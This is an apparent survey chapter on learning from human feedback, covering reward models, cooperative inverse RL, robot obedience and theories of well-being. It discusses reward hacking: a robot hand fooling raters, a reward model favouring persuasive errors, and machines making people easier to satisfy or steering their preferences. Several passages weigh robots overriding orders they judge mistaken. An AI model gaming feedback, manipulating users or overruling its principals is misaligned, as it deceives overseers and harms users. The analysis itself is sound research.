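Twenty-six volunteers judged the moves in recorded games of the video game Pac-Man, and a learner using the method then played 1,000 games on each of two boards with the help of their judgements. It averaged 462 and 413 points on the two boards, compared with 426 and 354 for a learner without a teacher. With a simulated teacher that knew one way to win and judged every move by it, the learner averaged only 444 and 372. The volunteers probably did better because they also approved of other ways to win. A teacher who makes mistakes can therefore be more useful than a perfectly consistent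 one with a narrow idea of success.

The volunteers made no comment on about 30% of the moves, and the formula gives silence no meaning. Counting silence as approval improved the scores, even for volunteers who had heard that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. This may be because people tend to stay silent when things are going well, as Cobot's contented users seem to have done. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, so calling every move good also worked better than calling every move bad. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the choice of recordings.

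### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

Policy shaping and TAMER both assume that a teacher's comment on an action does not depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, but participants' feedback on its first step depended on what they had come to expect. On a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), the average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

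Their algorithm, COACH, reads feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

advantage = value of taking this action now and then behaving as usual − value of behaving as usual

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner usually takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise. Once the learner usually takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of −5 and deserves criticism. The best action then has an advantage near zero, so a satisfied teacher would have no feedback to give. This fits the decline in Cobot's feedback, and COACH leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged when the teacher is silent. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a physical robot in five behaviours.

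The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual "alright" walk has an advantage of zero, yet people clearly punished it, at least as much as they punished the dog whose performance had got worse. People seem to have compared the dog both with its past performance and with some standard of their own.

### Choices as signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single interpretation for demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and even switching it off. In each case, they argue, the person makes a choice from a set of options, often without thinking of it as one, and better options are more likely. The usual formula is

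P(choosing c) = e^(β × reward of c) / (sum of the same expression over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, still uses this model for both demonstrations and comparisons.

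With two options and β = 1, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model (1952), which reward models use to predict a rater's choice. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the true reward remains unobserved. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's terms, a reward model estimates u\* while holding Ω fixed.

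If the interpretation is right, even the teacher's mistakes are useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that a perfectly reliable teacher always chooses A over B if A is better, so the learner never finds out by how much. A teacher with β = 1 chooses A 55% of the time when A is better by 0.2, and 88% of the time when A is better by 2. The learner can therefore infer the size of the gap from how often the teacher makes mistakes, provided it knows β, as the paper assumes.

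In statistical theory, the estimated scores approach the true ones if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces through a long line of papers. But people don't always choose that way, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two violations. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality stands out in each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Raters may also want different things. If half of them always choose the short answer and half the long one, the pooled votes look the same as if everyone were indifferent. Comparisons of two answers cannot in general recover the mix of tastes in such a group, so raters have to rank three or more.

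The standard formula also leaves out what the rater saw or believed. It relates her choices to the quality of the answers as if she had noticed everything relevant. When she prefers a persuasive answer because she missed its error, the reward model raises its score for answers of that kind. The robot in the rug example made the same mistake when it assumed its owner was always watching. An assistant trained to earn high scores from such a model would behave much like a signal maximizer, even though the scores were meant to estimate what people want.

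### Teachers who choose their signals

So far the teacher has reacted to the learner without planning what the learner will conclude. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the teacher can plan this too. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers which rewards would explain someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee and fetch some, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

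Both players gain if the robot understands what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot doesn't know at first which she prefers.

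If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips, but can't tell how slight the preference is, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own output by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

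The best way to demonstrate a task may therefore differ from the best way to perform it, and designers should expect people to give up some efficiency to get a point across. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that also works when the human is not perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. These solutions are calculated for two well-coordinated players, and real people may not teach so cleverly.

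A person can choose good signals only if she knows roughly what the learner already believes. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) considers a robot with several teachers. Each teacher's understanding of what the robot knows goes out of date while the others are teaching. The robot then picks the statement about its current beliefs that will correct the teacher's understanding most efficiently.

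### Wishes that signals cannot tell apart

A learner can have unlimited data and still not know what the teacher wants. Suppose one teacher likes tidy rooms and presses the correct button 90% of the time, while another likes messy rooms and presses the wrong button 90% of the time. Both press "good" for a tidy room with probability 0.9 and for a messy one with probability 0.1, so the learner can't tell them apart from their button presses. We rule out the second teacher because we know such people are rare, but the learner must get that knowledge from a source other than the button presses.

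Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that different guesses about what a teacher wants and how the teacher signals it can predict the same observations but call for different actions. The best the learner can do then is weight each possible wish by its starting probability and choose the action that is best on average. That choice depends on the designer's initial assumptions, however long the teaching goes on.

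Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can show the teacher something new. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this happens. It starts from a well-known failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera. People who watched the video approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. If the learner knew what these people believed, it could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

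In their model, the value of an outcome is the sum of what each of its features is worth to the person. Her feedback is the same kind of sum, but over the features she believes are present. In the cleaning example, let "the dust is gone" be worth x and "the room looks tidy" be worth y. An owner who sees only a tidy room believes both are true, so her feedback reveals x + y. If that total is 10, x could be 10 and y could be 0, or the other way round. If she watches the dust go under the rug, she believes only that the room looks tidy, so her feedback reveals y. Subtracting y from the first total gives x.

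More generally, the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs vary enough, across everything the learner can show them, to isolate the value of every possible combination of features. This condition is demanding, and the learner must also know which features the person thinks in terms of and what they believe on seeing each outcome. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent the true one. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

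### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Cederborg concedes that every interpretation of a teacher's signals that a designer can implement is wrong, and argues that some are still less wrong than others. That is fair, but a slightly wrong interpretation can be worse than none if it makes the learner overrule its teacher.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who gives orders and sometimes chooses badly. One robot always obeys. Another treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences, then does what it estimates is best. If its model of the person is correct, the ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are right.

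Milli and colleagues then gave the robot incorrect models. A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes did little harm to a robot that acts on the single most likely explanation of its orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Leaving out a feature the person cares about was more dangerous, because the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed orders.

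Suppose the cleaning robot's model includes dust and tidiness but not the fact that the rug is a fragile heirloom. The owner tells the robot to leave the rug alone. Lifting the rug would remove more dust, and nothing in the model explains her order, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and lifts the rug anyway.

Milli and colleagues propose checking a robot's model by how it responds to the first order it receives. A robot that acts on the most likely explanation should almost always obey that order, because it has no other evidence. If it would disobey that early, its model is probably missing something and it should fall back on obedience. They conclude that robots should eventually use judgement about orders but for now err on the side of following them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes later methods in which a robot flags human input that its hypotheses can't explain.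 The paper's own method uses such a diagnosis to decide which comparisons to ask the person for.

Sometimes the person has no way to express the missing information. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) examines a robot arm that people can correct by adding a fixed adjustment to its movements. They can use this to fix a grasp that keeps missing by a few centimetres, but not to tell the robot "the other bowl". The robot lacked a target or a plan for more than 70% of the instructions it failed, and no amount of this kind of feedback would help with those.

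Teachers also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods modelled people's imperfections but still assumed that each person behaves in a fixed way, although people may be learning the task themselves. Designers can also try to change the teacher instead of the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to compare clips of behaviour in the way the algorithm assumed. An algorithm might assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward, or that they prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Under the second assumption, people can prefer a clip that starts in a bad position and makes the most of it, even over one that collects more reward.

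### Misread feedback in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of ordinary users and observers suggest that real signals are much less tidy than the cases above. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed 816 statements by people who had watched reinforcement learners. Many mistook exploration for aimlessness and wrote comments such as "It didn't learn anything". A teacher who makes this mistake may punish a learner for trying something new, and a learner that treats the punishment as a judgement of the action will draw the wrong conclusion.

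According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), designers of recommendation feeds often read people's ordinary behaviour only as a sign of what they like. But 21 participants said they ignored or swiped past posts to tell the system what they disliked, and 12 said they stopped using a platform or switched to another for the same reason. A system that learns only from what people engage with would miss this feedback.

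Chat assistants have the added difficulty that users don't know what the system has understood. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants missed having the facial expressions that would show whether a human listener had followed them, and they often gave vague feedback or gave up. Even a clear complaint can have several causes. Besides a poor answer, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers an unclear prompt and a refused request. Each calls for a different change in behaviour. If a user is angry about a justified refusal, for instance, the assistant shouldn't learn to comply.

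*UXBench* (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with AI assistants and found that users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, in about 0.16% of sessions. The same sample contained 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. The researchers count both as signs of dissatisfaction but warn that such behaviour is ambiguous. Someone who repeats a request may be unhappy with the answer, or may have liked it and want another. Repeated requests therefore give a designer far more data than dislike clicks, but the designer must first decide what the repetitions mean.

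## Which satisfaction to aim for: feeling pleased, getting what one wants, or informed approval

Even a learner that reads every signal correctly needs to know what to aim for. Suppose a novelist shows an assistant the draft of her book. Praise would please her tonight. But she wants a certain publisher to accept the book, and the assistant could help by making the draft more conventional. If she could see how the published book would look to her in ten years, she might prefer to spend another year on it and risk a refusal.

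Praise serves her felt satisfaction. A contract with the publisher would bring her *fulfilment*, which means that a wish comes true, whether or not the person knows it. The extra year serves her informed preferences. "Pleasing her" could mean any of these, and philosophers have long argued over which of them matters for a good life.

### Hibbard's happiness machines

There is a good case for aiming at felt satisfaction. People usually know better than anyone else whether they feel pleased, and they often show it in ways a machine can detect. It is also hard to see how something could be good for a person if it never made any difference to how her life felt. *Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only displeasure is bad in itself.

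Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wanted to make human happiness the goal of machines far more intelligent than people. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more capable machines as the source of their reward. Those machines would learn to predict human happiness and act on the predictions, which Hibbard described as unconditional love for all humans.

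Hibbard himself warned against using a single number such as average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy one dies. He wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised other objections in a mailing-list exchange that Hibbard (2003) quotes. He argued that such a machine could meet its goal by giving people a pleasure drug, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces, and that it would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. By 2006 his example had changed from mannequins to a galaxy tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

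Hibbard answered in 2003 that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of what it does, and that its model of the world would link happiness to family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness to loneliness and addiction. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him but never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, which would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. He also pointed to a design from 2004 in which the recogniser keeps learning, and the people it currently recognises confirm what counts as happiness.

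In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that training examples cannot determine the boundary of a concept. Suppose developers label some photographs of smiles "yes" and photographs of frowns, cats and boats "no". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits every label, but so does one that also accepts molecular smiley faces, because the training set contained none. The machine's way of generalising determines which rule it learns, while the correct rule depends on what the designers care about.

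His other argument does not depend on the recogniser making a mistake. Suppose it identifies exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

Hibbard was partly right about the recogniser, since today's image models easily tell a drawn smile from a smiling person. But accuracy on ordinary pictures is not enough if a powerful learner searches for whatever scores highest, because the search will favour any unusual case that the recogniser gets wrong. In his 2003 answer, Hibbard also confuses the information a machine has with what it is rewarded for. A machine could correctly record that a drugged woman has lost her friends and her freedom and still receive full reward for her smile.

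Another participant in the 2006 discussion suggested that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that some happiness is not drug-induced ecstasy, and cited psychologists' distinction between *hedonic* happiness, or pleasure, and *eudaimonic* happiness, which comes from living well and using one's abilities. The distinction is sensible, but it abandons the original target, because a face can show pleasure but not whether a life is going well.

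Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded the main point, that a machine could maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. His target by then was "long-term life satisfaction". He considered the smiley-face argument moot. His later design, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), has a utility function based on human values and a condition that rules out actions that corrupt the source of reward.

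### The experience machine

What is wrong with making people easy to satisfy, if they end up satisfied? The best-known attempt at an answer is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but it feels as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend, and you believe it is real. Every two years you come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences.

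Nozick expected most people to refuse a life in the tank. If experiences were all that mattered, they would have no reason to. He concluded that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the corresponding experiences.

Hedonists can reply that people refuse because they are attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could go back to their real lives. 87% chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 46% when told nothing about their real lives, and half when told that they were really rich artists in Monaco. So attachment to the familiar explains some of the reluctance to plug in. But about half of the students would leave a pleasant illusion for a reality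 they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about experience.

Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues instead, in *In Defense of Happiness*, that people want contact with reality because this desire has usually made them happier, so the desire is no evidence that reality matters apart from happiness. That may explain where the desire comes from, but it doesn't show that the desire is mistaken. A hedonist can also say that people who refuse the tank are wrong about what is good for them.

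The last reply might save hedonism as a theory of well-being, but it gives a designer little help. A machine that put people in the tank against their will would be overruling them based on a disputed theory. James Griffin wrote in *Well-Being* (1986) that, in important areas of his life, he preferred "bitter truth to comfortable delusion". He would rather have people's real reactions than affection convincingly faked by actors. A machine that aims only to make him feel satisfied cannot respect that wish, because the actors would please him more.

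### Wishes that come true

*Desire theories* of well-being say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. They handle the rug and tank cases easily, because a wish for a clean flat is fulfilled only if the flat is clean. They also let each person decide what counts, so a machine does not have to settle whether truth matters more than comfort.

One difficulty is that a person's wish can come true without their knowing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, after he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. It seems implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better, so he considers a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. He then describes an exiled parent who tried to bring up his children well and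 will never learn that their lives have gone badly, partly through his mistakes. Even the narrower theory counts this as bad for the parent.

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Chris Heathwood removes the problem in another way. He argues that what benefits a person is wanting something and believing that she has it, and that pleasure consists in this. The stranger's recovery then does not benefit Parfit. But the owner who wrongly believes that her flat is clean benefits as much as if it were, despite the dust under the rug. A theory could require both that the wish comes true and that the person believes it has. This would handle both cases, but the exiled parent's failure would then not be bad for him.

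Whether getting what one wants is good for a person matters less to a designer than to a philosopher of well-being, because a designer can build a machine that does what people want without first settling whether it benefits them. For example, someone may reasonably ask a machine to help a stranger, even if she would gain nothing from the stranger's recovery.

Mistaken wishes are a more practical problem. Suppose a man wants a slice of pie and does not know he is allergic to it. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that a desire theory can handle such cases without asking what the man would want if he were better informed. Eating the pie is good for him in itself because he wants it, but it frustrates many of his later desires, such as the desire not to be ill. If the pie adds 2 to his welfare and the illness takes away 10, he is worse off by 8. A machine that followed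 this theory would have to know about the allergy and add up his desires over time, and it would sometimes act against what he wants now.

Adding up fulfilled desires creates a further problem. Parfit imagines someone who offers to improve your life by making you addicted to a drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you would always have plenty of the drug. The injections would bring no pleasure but would prevent pain. If each fulfilled desire counts in proportion to its strength, the addiction would make your life much better. Parfit would instead give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, and most people would not want this addiction. A machine rewarded for fulfilling wishes could increase its reward by creating strong wishes that are easy to fulfil, much as Hibbard's machine could by making people easier to please.

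People also learn to want only what they can get. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen argued that the women had good reason to complain and had learned not to. A machine that responded to complaints and requests would have helped the men first. Giving the widows more facts might not have changed this, because what people ask for can reflect low expectations rather than false beliefs.

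The opposite mistake is to dismiss people's contentment whenever an outsider thinks their circumstances are poor. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) criticises philosophers who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives in this way. A machine therefore should not assume that people who ask for little need little, or that they have deceived themselves.

### The ideal adviser

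Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and situation, who would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie depends on what this *ideal adviser* would want him to want.

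This theory is appealing because it corrects mistakes without imposing anyone else's values, since the adviser's concerns come from Lonnie's own. Cederborg and Oudeyer define a robot's success in nearly the same way, and one of their examples shows why the adviser has to judge on the actual person's behalf.

A man called Steve expects someone called Bill to break into his building. He buys a robot with a camera and an alarm so that he can take revenge by showing the police a video of Bill breaking in. One night a masked person drives a truck through the door and starts loading the truck with Steve's things. The robot can see that this person is much taller than Bill, and it knows that it is expensive and might get stolen. It hides, sounds the alarm and sends Steve a video feed. Steve, at home, orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, punishes it for hiding and tells it to move forward.

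A signal maximizer would probably obey to avoid more punishment. But if Steve knew that the burglar was not Bill and would take the robot on sight, he would presumably want it to stay hidden, so the robot should disobey him.

Now suppose Steve will never find out that it wasn't Bill unless the robot moves forward. He may care more about learning this than about keeping the robot. Say the robot is worth 10 to him and the knowledge 15. Moving forward then gains him 5, even though he loses the robot. For an informed Steve in the same position, the move is worth −10, because he already knows it wasn't Bill. If the robot did what would be best for the informed Steve, it would stay hidden, and the real Steve would go on blaming Bill.

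Cederborg and Oudeyer admit that many other facts could change the answer. If Steve understood more about how his own mind works, he might give up on revenge. If he understood the effects of overcrowded prisons, he might not want Bill locked up. The robot might also crush a butterfly by moving forward, and so save Steve from a fatal crash the next day, when the butterfly would have distracted him as he drove. They reply that every objective has unforeseeable consequences in a complicated world, and that a robot can only make its best guess.

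That answer is fair for the butterfly, which would be a problem for any robot whose objective counted Steve's death as bad. It is less convincing for revenge, because whether Steve would give up on revenge depends on how much we change him before asking, and it isn't obvious how much we should.

### Which informed person?

David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) points out that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they learn them. Steve might learn the same facts about prison overcrowding from a table of figures as from a film shot in a crowded cell, yet want different things afterwards. Requiring his approval to be "fully informed" therefore doesn't settle which presentation to use.

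David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asks how an adviser could compare whole lives. She may have to live a life to know what it is like, but some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. An Amish woman who has never known another way of life has experiences that someone who remembers many other lives cannot have. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. She could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end, but she would still have to judge the lives from some final point of view. Sobel adds that an adviser with such wide experience might see the actual person as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this person would be better off dead.

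Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the fully informed adviser would still be the same person in the sense that matters, because absorbing that much information would change someone's character and concerns. The actual person could then reasonably ask why the opinion of someone so different should decide what is good for her.

These objections apply less to Cederborg and Oudeyer's version than to Railton's, because the informed teacher needs to know only what is relevant to one choice. Learning that the burglar is too tall to be Bill doesn't make Steve a different person, and neither does learning that there is dust under a rug. The objections become serious when a machine advises on a career, a marriage or revenge, because the relevant knowledge could include what each kind of life is like, and learning that could change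 the person.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, suggest giving each possible life to a separate copy of the person and letting the copies negotiate like members of a parliament. No copy then has to hold incompatible experiences, but someone still has to set the voting rules. Sobel's pity problem is less serious if the adviser has to judge as though she were about to take the actual person's place. Velleman's objection is harder to answer, but a machine could check whether its answer stays the same under several fair ways of presenting the facts. If the answer changes, the machine has good reason to ask before acting.

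### Approval after reflection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more modest standard. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate highest "upon reflection", rather than searching for the best outcome. The operator need not know everything and might just think for a few hours in ordinary conditions. The reflecting operator would then be much closer to the actual one than Lonnie-Plus is to Lonnie.

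Unlike a signal maximizer, this *approval-directed agent* gains nothing by hiding dust, because it predicts how the owner would rate the action "sweep the dust under the rug" if she thought about it. That rating doesn't depend on whether she is at home.

But the ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under a car, and the agent's operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the right choice 1 and the wrong one 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the operator instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the detour's, so the agent takes the detour.

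Because of this caution, the agent can be no better than its operator's judgement. A chess program of this kind would play moves that look good to the operator and pass over a brilliant move that he could not appreciate even after long thought. The operator can also make mistakes, and an agent that searches widely for the highest rating may find an action that sounds good but isn't. Informed preferences set a higher standard in both respects, because the informed person knows how the action turns out. But a developer cannot collect such preferences directly, because no real operator knows everything, even after an afternoon's thought.

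Researchers have begun to train systems along these lines. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner discussed MONA, a method that gives an AI two rewards at each step. One scores how well it has done at the task so far, and the other scores how sensible its action looks to people as part of a long-term plan. The AI maximizes the sum for that step alone, so its foresight comes from the people who judge its plans, and it gains nothing by setting up a later reward.

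### When the machine changes what people want

All these targets assume that the person's wishes already exist for the machine to discover, but a machine that talks to someone every day can also change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her earlier self.

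Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's reward function change, partly in response to the machine. In their simplest example, a machine can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100, because he doesn't want it. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each exposure is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, exposing him at every step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any machine that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him.

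Relying on Bob's original preferences seems to fix this, but the same approach fails in another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that serves his original preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he became.

The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

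| Whose judgement counts | Reason for choosing it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | She is the one living through it | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier wishes count for nothing, so manipulation pays |
| The person at the start | Later changes of mind earn the machine nothing | She may get stuck with old views, or end up like Derek |
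| The person she would have become without the machine | This leaves room for natural growth | The machine cannot help her do better than that, and some influence still pays |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The machine cannot manipulate her | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Future changes earn the machine nothing | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays at once |
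| One chosen version of the person | One version may clearly be right | Someone has to choose it, and Derek's problem can return |
| Every version she could become | None of them may be worse off than if the machine did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Informed preferences belong in the row for one chosen version. They help when a person changes her mind because she learned something, but less with Alice, who might know every relevant fact about fast food both before and after she stops worrying.

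The mathematics cannot settle such cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers as in Bob's example could fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. The machine might coax him into exercise that he dreads at first and later loves. The two stories differ in how the machine changes Bob and whether the change is good, and neither appears in the totals. Carroll and colleagues still hope for acceptable compromises, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

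Later work considers this problem in machines that people treat as companions. Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* that people's preferences and well-being develop within a relationship with an AI. They ask how such a system should weigh present comfort against long-term interests, and how it can protect people's autonomy and their relationships with each other.

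### Serving a role instead of a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target altogether. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty or honesty. A preference for one option over another doesn't reveal these reasons, so a machine that learns only preferences may extend them to new situations in ways the person would reject. People also sometimes can't rank their options. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A single utility function must score one option higher or both the same, so it misrepresents this person.

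They accept informed preferences as a partial solution when preferences change through learning or reflection. But a person's values can also change because she takes up an art or a new way of life, or because she has adapted to oppression or addiction. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, and full information gives no reason to favour either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should meet the standards of its role. By the standards of a good assistant, a general assistant should admit when it is uncertain what the person wants, and should not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It should help the person's values develop without manipulation, and refuse to harm others on the person's behalf. They argue that chat assistants are already trained partly this way. A rater who judges which of two answers is more helpful or truthful is applying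 a standard, and may not be reporting which answer she would personally enjoy.

An obvious objection is that the definition of a good assistant still depends on preferences. An assistant that ignored what its user wanted would not be a good one, and someone has to decide the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both points. The machine would still learn each user's preferences, but as information about how to help, and the people affected would have to negotiate the standards. A ban on manipulation also leaves open where manipulation begins, which is the question Alice and Bob raise.

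The proposal is most useful where the other targets give no answer. If the informed versions of a person disagree, a machine that maximizes a utility function still has to pick one of them, while a good assistant can let the person choose. It could remind Alice of what she asked for earlier before ordering anything. It could give the novelist its honest opinion of her draft, explain what another year of work might achieve, and help with whichever plan she chose.

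## When a teacher's signals belong in the utility function

Someone who asks a machine to make her laugh seems to want the laugh itself, whereas the cleaning robot's owner uses the button only to give feedback on its work. To tell whether a signal counts for its own sake in the learner's utility function, the designer can ask whether the learner would gain by producing the signal while changing nothing else the teacher cares about. If it would, the designer should check that the teacher wants the signal to count in this way.

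If the cleaning robot can raise its score by pressing its own "good" button, the designer has built a signal maximizer. The owner gets nothing from that press, so it shouldn't count. But a smile does belong in the utility function when someone is having her portrait taken, because she wants a smile on her face when the shutter opens, even if it comes from saying "cheese".

When a teacher asks a machine for a joke, her laugh may be the goal or only evidence that the goal was met. Most people who ask for a joke want to be amused, and a laugh is good evidence that they are. They would feel cheated if the machine used laughing gas to make them laugh without anything being funny. An actor who needs a convincing laugh for a recording might accept the gas, because the laugh itself is the goal.

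### What it costs to teach

Answering questions takes time, which teachers care about. Suppose each question lowers the owner's utility by 0.1 and a wrong guess by the robot lowers it by 1. If the robot's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing loses 0.3 on average, so the robot should ask. If the chance is 5%, guessing loses only 0.05 on average, so the robot should guess. The two options are equally good at 10%.

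That assumes the owner always answers correctly. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking carries an expected loss of 0.1 from the interruption and another 0.1 from her mistakes, so the break-even point rises to 20%. Repetition lowers the break-even point. If the same choice will come up 20 times and one correct answer would settle it, a 5% chance of being wrong every time is an expected loss of 1, so asking once is well worth the 0.1 lost to the interruption.

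In this example, the utility function includes the act of signalling but not the signal's content. "Well done" and "not like that" interrupt the owner equally, and each lowers utility by 0.1. The robot gains nothing by turning a complaint into praise, but it does gain by not asking her a question whose answer wouldn't change what it does.

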